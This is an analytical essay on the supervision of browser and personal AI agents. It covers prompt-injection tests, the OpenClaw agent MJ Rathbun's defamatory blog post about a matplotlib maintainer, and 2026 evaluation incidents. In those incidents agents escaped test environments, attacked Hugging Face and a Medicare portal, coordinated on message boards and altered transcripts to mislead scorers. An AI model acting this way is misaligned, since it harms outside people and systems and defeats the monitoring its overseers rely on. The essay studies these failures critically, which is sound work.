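When a person signs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site then treats anyone using that browser as the account holder. An agent using that browser to read one delivery notice in a Gmail account can also send mail from the account, delete old messages and open password-reset emails from other services.

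Access is widest when the agent works in the user's everyday browser. In Atlas, the browser OpenAI launched in October 2025, the agent could act "just as you would", according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). OpenAI now offers a Chrome extension for tasks on sites where the user is already signed in, such as LinkedIn, Salesforce and Gmail. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* warns that Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change all their data on all websites. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension needs a similarly powerful permission to click, type and take screenshots.

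By default, OpenAI's agent also asks before it uses each new website. This permission doesn't limit what the agent can do on the site, so a user who allows a webmail site allows the agent to both read and send email. Jer Crane had a similar problem at PocketOS, where the Railway token covered operations he had never meant to allow.

A separate browser narrows the agent's access further. OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer without the user's cookies, saved passwords or open tabs. The user signs in to each site through a form that keeps the password from the model. But the agent doesn't need the password once the user is signed in, and the sign-in lasts into later tasks until it expires. Someone who signs in to check an electricity bill may leave that account open to the agent during an unrelated task the next week. Willison (2025) worried about the same feature in Operator after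 a demonstration in which an attacker's instructions led the agent to a signed-in Hacker News account and got it to leak the account's private email address.

Websites could help by giving agents fewer rights than people. ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, attached a digital signature to every request it sent, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. A bank could have refused a transfer from the agent, but only if it checked for the signature.

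### Which actions need a confirmation

OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user before finalising an action that affects the world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces part of Operator's built-in instructions, which required it to ask before the last step but not before adding items to a cart. The shoe buyer would get one question in ordinary language just before paying, which is a far better use of a person's attention than a prompt for every click.

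Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 tasks like those it expected users to set. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. In the other five, the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and got an item wrong in a food order.

OpenAI then tested Operator on 607 tasks involving risky actions, and Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. The company says confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On that estimate, a rate of five serious errors per 100 tasks would fall to about one per 200. But the 92% figure doesn't measure how often users would spot a mistake when asked to confirm it. If users caught half of the errors they were asked about, confirmations would stop only 46% of all errors.

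Later versions scored about the same. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) put a newer model into Operator and reported a rate of 94% overall and 100% for the financial transactions in the test. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported 91%, which the company called an underestimate. For payments, high-stakes messages and changes to who can see a document, the rate was 99.9% or 100%. The May version of Operator scored 92.1% in the July comparison rather than 94%, so a difference of two or three points means little.

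Refusals are a separate safeguard, for tasks OpenAI didn't want the agent to do even with the user's consent. In a test on artificial examples, Operator refused 94% of high-risk tasks such as bank transactions. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, a lower rate than either version of Operator (92% and 98%).

Both safeguards, like Jason Lemkin's code freeze, depend largely on the model behaving as intended. The user gets a confirmation request only if the model recognises that it should stop. The AI Agent Index also records that ChatGPT agent could in some cases continue without an answer after requesting feedback from the user.

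OpenAI's rules have changed with each product:

| Product | Asks the user before | Requires the user to watch | Refuses or cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Purchases, messages, deletions | Certain sites, such as email | Bank transactions, stock trades |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Purchases, messages, changes to permissions | Email, banking and similar accounts | Account transfers, gambling, buying regulated goods |
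| Atlas, from October 2025 | Purchases and other sensitive steps | Certain sites, such as banks | Running code in the browser, downloading files |
| Cloud browser, July 2026 | Actions that are hard to undo or commit the user | No requirement listed | Signing in, paying |
| Cloud browser, November 2026 | The same, and by default each new website | No requirement listed | Some actions, unspecified |

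The rule about confirming consequential actions has hardly moved since Operator. OpenAI has changed the other two columns much more.

### From watching to working unattended

Operator ran in "watch mode" on sensitive sites, pausing if the user became inactive or left the page. ChatGPT agent kept this rule. In Atlas, the agent paused on sites such as banks to make sure the user was looking, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. The pause was enforced, unlike an instruction to pay attention, but it couldn't make the user understand what was on the screen. When Atlas appeared, Willison complained that its main defence against hostile pages seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times".

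Constant supervision suits a task of a few minutes but defeats the purpose of an agent that works for hours, which OpenAI went on to build. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes record that in February 2026 the company made the Atlas agent more persistent at tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of emails. In July it launched ChatGPT Work, which it promised could work on a project for hours. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) contrasts this with Atlas tasks, which tended to stop after a few minutes. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August and has also withdrawn ChatGPT agent.

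At launch, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work could use only public pages and would stop if a site required a login or payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. By November, OpenAI had rewritten that page, and the agent could now use signed-in accounts, reconcile invoices, update accounting records, and continue after the user had closed the computer. It still had to ask before making a payment or confirming a booking. OpenAI had also added safeguards, including a second model that checks sign-in requests for phishing.

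OpenAI's *Computer Use* guidance advises users to "stay present for sensitive flows" when an agent works on their own machine, but they can ignore this advice. Users also don't have to approve each website themselves. In the cloud browser, they can let ChatGPT review each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI recommends against. In Codex, OpenAI lets Auto-review decide on new websites in the user's place, but requests to control a desktop application still go to the user.

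Anthropic's extension lets users supervise Claude more closely if they want to. In March 2026, users of its "Ask before acting" mode approved a plan, and Claude could then complete the whole job alone except for certain high-risk actions. The mode is now called Manual, and Anthropic says Claude asks before each action. Users who approve every click while buying shoes will probably stop reading the requests, as users of coding agents often do. The same menu also offers automatic approval, and users can schedule tasks to repeat daily or weekly. In TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension*, the reviewer admitted that he didn't watch the whole time and might not know if the agent had got into one of his accounts.

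### Prompt injection: an instruction the user never gave

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page gives an example of prompt injection. A user asks the agent to choose a restaurant for a group dinner, using their calendar and recent emails. One of the pages the agent opens contains a comment in which an attacker tells agents to find a password-reset code in the user's email and send it to another website. The model receives the user's request and the comment in the same input, and it may act on both.

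The user approved a restaurant search and gave the agent access to email for that purpose. They did not approve sending anyone a code, and may not know the comment exists. A confirmation prompt would help if it described the action accurately, but the attacker has diverted the model that controls whether one appears. Watching might also help if the user happens to be looking during the few seconds that the email is open.

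Developers therefore need defences that don't rely on the user. OpenAI tested Operator's model on 31 attack scenarios that had worked against earlier versions. The model was susceptible to 62% of them with no mitigations and 23% after OpenAI had trained it to resist them. A separate monitor watched the screen and paused the agent when it detected a suspected attack. It caught 76 of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. However, OpenAI had built the 77 attempts from its own testing sessions, and real attackers will try other methods.

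ChatGPT agent's model resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and send it out, compared with 75% for the later version of Operator. Those figures exclude the monitors and confirmations, so fewer attacks would have worked against the finished product. Still, a third of the attacks got past the first layer of defence in a product that could sign in to people's email. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

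### The Trajectory Labs evaluation, July 2026

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare its models with OpenAI's, and published the results in August alongside its case for auto mode. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the loss of private data. Anthropic reports the rates below as percentages, and the counts are calculated from 720 attempts per model.

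| Model and setting | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, permission checks bypassed | About 2 of 2,160 in total | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so there were almost no attacks left for it to stop. Anthropic nevertheless presents this result as evidence that auto mode protects against prompt injection. The test is much more informative about Auto-review, which stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol with full access.

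Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison. It's unclear whom this favoured. Attacks developed on one Claude model might transfer more easily to another, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive, but Anthropic may also have trained its newer models to resist the attacks that worked on the old one. The comparison didn't include attacks developed against the tested models themselves, which a real attacker would use.

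The evaluation also used Trajectory Labs' own connection to Chrome, so it left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI's model did worse on browser tasks, where those safeguards might have mattered. The sample of 72 scenarios is also small. If 4% of all comparable attacks worked every time, a sample that size would still contain none of them about one time in 20.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. It released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in chat and more often when attacks came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

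By September OpenAI had a better model, GPT-6 Astra. Unintended behaviour in the company's computer-use safety test fell from 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with Astra, according to Tenten, an agency that summarised OpenAI's figures. With Auto-review, the rates were 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra. OpenAI's test was different from the Trajectory Labs test, so these figures don't show how Astra compares with Claude.

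Other results also favour Anthropic, though some attacks still succeeded. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces figures from a more general benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate after repeated attempts is more relevant because an attacker can post the same malicious instructions on many pages or rewrite them until they work.

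The attacker's skill matters as much as the number of attempts. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Johann Rehberger, the outside researcher who claimed in August to get past Claude Code's auto mode, reports an 80% success rate with Opus 5, according to Willison. His figure is self-reported and concerns a coding agent, not a browser agent. But the same combination of auto mode and Opus 5 had just stopped all 720 attempts in Trajectory Labs' test, which suggests that result depended a good deal on which attacks Trajectory Labs had chosen.

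### Can a purchase or a sent message be undone?

Users give browser agents access by signing in for them or by installing an extension in a browser that is already signed in. A task rarely needs everything the account can do. OpenAI recommends using a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the task, and such a connection can at least restrict the agent to certain operations.

The user reviews the steps the agent asks about, while automated monitors review some of the rest. With a sensible confirmation rule, the user can supervise a payment well by checking the shop, the item and the price. Supervision is much weaker for the twenty pages the agent might have read beforehand, one of which may have changed its goal.

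Some errors take longer to notice than others. If an agent orders the wrong shoes, the buyer finds out when the parcel arrives. If it sets a medication reminder for the wrong date, the user may not notice until after missing a dose, and a person whose private data it leaks may never find out.

People can often undo a purchase by cancelling the order, returning the goods or disputing the card payment, though this takes time. A transfer to the wrong account is harder to recover, which is a good reason for the refusals OpenAI built into its early agents. A sent message usually can't be taken back once someone has read it. Users can change a leaked password, but they can't make a leaked medical record private again. The recovery premise is therefore weaker for browser agents than for databases like PocketOS's, which Railway could restore, so it matters more to stop a harmful action beforehand.

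Most of these errors would hurt one person or one business and fall far short of a catastrophe. A successful prompt injection could do wider harm, because an instruction planted on a popular page can reach every agent that reads it, and agents built on the same model are likely to share the same weakness. Developers can also deploy central defences quickly. After one testing session turned up new attacks on Operator, OpenAI raised its monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. But developers can respond this way only after someone notices an attack, and in this case OpenAI had engaged testers to look for them.

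## OpenClaw: personal agents with standing access to a user's accounts

OpenClaw is a free program that turns a language model into a personal agent on the user's computer. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025 as Warelay and renamed it several times before settling on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. He now works at OpenAI, and OpenClaw has its own foundation. OpenAI could strengthen Operator's defences within a day because it ran both the model and the program around it. Nobody has that control over OpenClaw, whose licence lets anyone copy, change and run the code.

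### Waking up every half hour

The owner talks to the agent through an ordinary messaging app. A program called the Gateway passes each message to a model, which may be a commercial one or an open one running at home, and carries out the tool calls the model returns. The agent's access depends on what the owner has connected, such as files, a shell, an email account or a login for GitHub, the site where programmers share code. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as equipping agents with "broad permissions and tools for personal use". The access usually outlasts the task, because an account stays connected until the owner disconnects it.

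Most of the agents in the earlier cases started work when somebody asked them to, but OpenClaw can also start on a timer. According to its documentation, OpenClaw by default sends the agent a prompt every 30 minutes when the agent is idle, in the same conversation the owner uses. The owner can write a checklist for these prompts, but OpenClaw sends them even without one. The model processes each prompt much as it would a message from the owner and can respond with tool calls. Someone who once asked the agent to keep up with the landlord's emails might find in the morning that it answered one at 4 a.m.

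At that rate the agent wakes 48 times a day, about 16 of them while its owner is asleep. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar command for another agent, Hermes, and gives the example of checking on a piece of software every ten minutes. OpenClaw and Hermes also support cron jobs, which can start a separate session at set times.

Permission prompts work poorly when the owner is asleep. An agent that needs approval at 4 a.m. has to wait for hours, so an owner who wants the work done overnight has a strong reason to let it proceed without asking.

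### A closed pull request

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. One of them, Shambaugh, explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that a surge of poor AI-written code had led the project to require a human behind every contribution who could show that they understood it.

On 10 February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun sent matplotlib a pull request. The request responded to a task labelled "Good first issue", a minor speed improvement (Willison, 2026). The agent's own blog post, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), describes a script that replaced all 52 uses of one function across 20 files. The project's automated tests failed almost at once because the replacement treated some arrays of numbers differently.

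Scott Shambaugh closed the request. The maintainers had reserved the task to help new programmers join the project, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken him.

The agent then published a 1,100-word blog post about Shambaugh and linked to it from the discussion of its code. It had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. The post accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, claimed that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as facts. Shambaugh worked out from the agent's GitHub activity that it had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the post eight hours into that 59-hour stretch, early on Wednesday 11 February.

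A day later the agent posted an apology, but the attack stayed online. According to heise's *WTF*, it admitted crossing a line and promised to read projects' guidelines more carefully and to write about the work instead of the people.

### "you respond, dont ask me"

The owner came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. In the statement Shambaugh quotes, they call the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to set up cron jobs for finding projects, submitting code and answering comments, and to blog frequently so they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When it told them about a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

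This owner received the kind of questions that Anthropic counts as oversight, and told the agent to stop asking them.

The owner denies ordering the attack and says they did not review the post before it went up. They learned of the negative feedback when the agent messaged them after sharing a link to the post, and they replied that it should "act more professional". They do not say when this exchange took place or why they left the agent running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology to Shambaugh, which begins, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

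OpenClaw keeps an agent's standing instructions about its personality in a file called SOUL.md. This agent's file included "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", along with an instruction not to let people or other AIs intimidate it. Shambaugh points out that this is tame compared with the elaborate prompts people use to get around a model's safety training. The file also contained a rule, described there as the only real one, that began "Don't be an asshole". The attack broke that rule but closely followed several of the other instructions, so it's hard to say whether the agent disobeyed its owner or obeyed a badly written file.

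The owner may not have written the whole file. OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the copy the owner published includes an instruction to tell the user about any change. The owner told Shambaugh they did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared or changed. An owner can therefore lose track of the agent's instructions as well as its actions, and the safeguard against this depends on the model reporting its own edits.

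### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its owner directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The long run of activity, the speed of the research and the difference between the agent's prose and the owner's support the first explanation. But the owner is anonymous, their statement and the SOUL.md file could be invented, and the only available activity records come from GitHub. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and notes that a lot of activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, came from people posing as bots.

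The percentages are the judgement of one careful person who was also the target. The 59 hours of activity are good evidence that software did the posting, but much weaker evidence that nobody gave it an order, since a one-line message from the owner would have left no trace on GitHub.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the owner approved the attack, because personalised harassment is now easy either way. That is reasonable from the next victim's point of view, but the limited-autonomy argument depends on the answer. If the owner approved the attack, a person was supervising the agent and used it to do harm, which is misuse rather than a failure of review. If the owner knew nothing until afterwards, the premise that a person was supervising the agent was false. On Anthropic's research blog, Lynch and colleagues cite the case as a real-world warning sign alongside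 their experiments on simulated misbehaviour. They treat the agent as having acted on its own, which is probably right, but they word it more firmly than the evidence supports.

### No employer and no second reviewer

The owner had limited the agent's access by running it in a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the owner's own, and giving it its own accounts. If it had gone wrong as PocketOS's agent did, the owner's personal files would have been safe.

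These precautions did not protect Shambaugh. The agent needed GitHub to submit code, and it used the same GitHub command-line tool to comment and to publish its blog, so it didn't have to find a stray token or break out of anything. The access premise more or less held in this case, because the agent used only the access its assigned work required, but it still harmed somebody. A narrower permission might have let it draft blog posts without publishing them, but the owner wanted the agent to run the blog on its own.

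An employer can discipline an engineer who skips a colleague's review, but nobody had that authority over MJ Rathbun's owner. The only person known to have reviewed the agent's code was Shambaugh, an unpaid stranger, and the agent attacked him for rejecting it.

The owner also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. One provider's model may have processed the search for Shambaugh's past work, and another's may have written the post. Each company could still train its model to refuse such a request, and Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude do refuse it on their own websites. But Anthropic can follow a whole Claude Code session and change the default for most of its users, and no provider could do either for this agent. An open model running at home has no provider to monitor it. GitHub was better placed than any model provider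 because the code, comments and blog all went through it, but it could have suspended the account only after somebody complained.

### Small damage and chosen settings

One can fairly object that the attack had little effect and that the owner chose to run the agent this way. Shambaugh himself initially called the attack "ineffectual". The code stayed out of matplotlib, and the maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth merging, whoever submitted it. The owner could have asked to see every post before publication.

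The point about settings supports the access premise, since the agent had the access its owner meant it to have. But it counts against the supervision premise, because the owner chose not to supervise the agent. It also doesn't apply to Shambaugh, who had not installed or agreed to anything. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the commercial incentive to keep control, but an anonymous hobbyist with no customers to lose has little such incentive.

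The size of the damage matters to the recovery premise. In his next post, Shambaugh wrote that the attack had been effective after all. About a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its blog rather than to his account or the original discussion. That figure is his impression, not a survey result, and he doesn't report losing work or standing in the project because of the attack.

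He was also well prepared, because he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked and had removed his personal information from data brokers' records. He found the post quickly because the agent had linked to it in the discussion, and he spent hours that day writing his own account. Someone who found such a post months later, after an employer had read it, would have far fewer options.

Even Shambaugh could not undo all the damage. Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, but a correction doesn't reach everyone who read the original. Shambaugh worries that one person with a hundred agents could do this kind of damage to thousands of people. That would be a serious social problem but far from a catastrophe, so the case is much stronger evidence against the supervision premise than against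 the argument's conclusion.

### What OpenClaw has changed

OpenClaw's scheduled wake-ups now give an attentive owner somewhat more control. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, which appears to describe an older version, says that messages from a wake-up went to nobody unless the owner chose a recipient. According to the current documentation, the agent sends its report to the owner as a direct message. If the owner deletes the scheduled job, it stays deleted when the program restarts, and additional agents have no wake-up schedule unless somebody creates one.

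These settings determine when an agent wakes and whom it reports to. They don't stop it from publishing something about a stranger between reports, and its owner can turn the reports off. Because anyone can copy and change the software, people can also keep running an older version or remove a restriction they dislike.

Shambaugh wants rules that would identify AI agents, make each one traceable to an owner who is liable for it, and require platforms to enforce this. Such rules would give owners a reason to review what their agents publish, but only if platforms could find the owners. In Shambaugh's case, the owner contacted him. He asked the owner to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account had become inactive by the time he published the owner's statement.

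## Agents that left their test environments in 2026

MJ Rathbun's owner was a hobbyist who preferred not to monitor it. The organisations that develop and test the most advanced models have security teams, detailed records of their agents' actions, and strong reasons to pay attention. But between January and July 2026, agents being tested or trained by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute attacked outside organisations over the internet, and some of these attacks went undiscovered for months.

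Most of these incidents happened during cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. During these tests, they switch off the safeguards that block hacking so that the results reflect the model's skill. Safety then depends mainly on the sandbox, and on somebody noticing if an agent gets out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

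Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Each had a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to produce a working attack on a piece of software. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Any agent given an impossible task had a reason to look for another way to pass.

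OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, without internet access. It later let two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 later took part in the attack.

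OpenAI (2026) initially said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the automated scorer. They could already produce the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

### Three warnings before the attack

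People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before July 11:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
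- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked that service offline, responders found that it had been compromised at administrator level. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or did not understand its significance, at the time of the July outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

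Of these incidents, the June alert most undermines the claim that models act only under close human supervision. When PocketOS lost its database, there was no sign that anyone had reviewed the deletion before it ran. In June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the people who investigated correctly identified the evaluation responsible but let it continue. Their decision is easier to understand in a cyber evaluation, because agents that are supposed to attack software produce alarming activity even when the test is going to plan. But that also makes human review less reliable in the tests where a mistake could do the most damage.

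### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July OpenAI received another alert, this time about agents attacking its own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security tools.

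While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that the company had already replaced two of them after the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its role in the attack the next day.

OpenAI discovered its link to the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck, because the activity behind the 19 July alert wasn't part of that attack. It would probably have learned of the link soon anyway, since Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

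Nearly all of this timeline comes from OpenAI. METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected the attack or responded to it, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

Agents also looked for ways to make their transcripts show a different command from the one that ran, and METR found small alterations of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both could be right if they are describing different records. Still, reviewing an agent's work afterwards is useful only if the agent can't edit the record.

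### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

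In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours with no human messages between the model's actions.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

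- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model decided that it was in a replica of the whole internet. When it realised its mistake, it stopped. Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, and in most of those reruns it continued the attack.
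- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, an explanation it has since withdrawn. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might do harm and continued much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The same problem applies to taking the Replit agent's "panic" literally.

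The company calls the behaviour reckless and the reasoning biased, because the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue. This counts as misalignment even though the model was trying to complete its assigned task.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran an evaluation 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident lasted from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI had publicly warned of the danger. Both models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

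The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the AISI technical paper that Willison quotes. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had already gone on for days by then.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Scott Shambaugh had faced a cruder version of this pressure in February. AISI and Anthropic published follow-up studies on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, and three other models did so in 0–13%. The behaviour varies a great deal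 between models, so a company cannot assume that a new one will stop where the last one did.

### Medicare: a research task

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June (18 June in the United States). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of documents that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

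The agent obtained public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had accessed personal information, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*.

OpenAI found the break-in on 11 August during a retrospective review of billions of runs, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). It did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but they did not discuss the break-in, according to the Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*.

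OpenAI emailed its notice to an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The government was also slow, but OpenAI's choice of channel made a delay likely.

### From action to discovery to notice

Discovery delay is the time it takes the people running an agent to find out about an action it took. It is a useful measure of supervision because it doesn't depend on what a company says about its procedures. If somebody is reviewing actions as they happen, the delay should be minutes at most.

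| Incident | Action | Discovery by those running the agent | Notice | Action to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Same day | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 6 to 8 months |
| AISI evaluation | 25–28 July | By 4 August | Made public on 4 August | 10 days at most |

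In the Hugging Face case, the victim already knew about the attack when OpenAI identified its source. The Medicare portal incident went undiscovered for 54 days, and OpenAI took another 30 days to send its email.

The measure misses cases like the 27 June alert, in which people noticed something and did nothing. It also leaves out any incident that nobody has found, so the real delays may be longer than those in the table. A long delay doesn't always mean that a company was careless at the time of discovery. Anthropic found its January incident because it kept looking after its first search, and a company that had stopped there would have a better record in this table.

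The delays also matter to the recovery premise. People can revoke a stolen credential at any time, but revoking it does little good if an agent has been using it for two months.

### Test conditions, faulty configuration and a narrow goal

OpenAI and Anthropic both point out that these agents weren't the products their customers use. OpenAI tested how readily its models would compromise systems outside an exercise when given the instructions and surrounding software that Codex normally has. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its level under the original test conditions. OpenAI also found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it checked.

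Anthropic reports that the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Both companies ran these tests after they knew what to look for, so the figures probably overstate how well the safeguards work. But even if the hundredfold drop is greatly overstated, it is reasonable to think that an ordinary Codex user faces a much smaller risk.

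Faulty configuration explains Anthropic's incidents well, since the company believes they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It explains less of what happened at OpenAI, where the agents got past a barrier by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and none of what happened at AISI, which had opened the connection on purpose.

The companies also say the models had narrow goals. Anthropic says its models tried only to solve the exercise, and never worked with other agents or hid what they had done. Adrien Carreira, one of Hugging Face's investigators, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

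Hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other and tried to deceive the scorer. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with those tasks. None of these agents needed ambitions of its own to break into a company, so an agent's narrow goal is limited reassurance to people whose systems get in the way.

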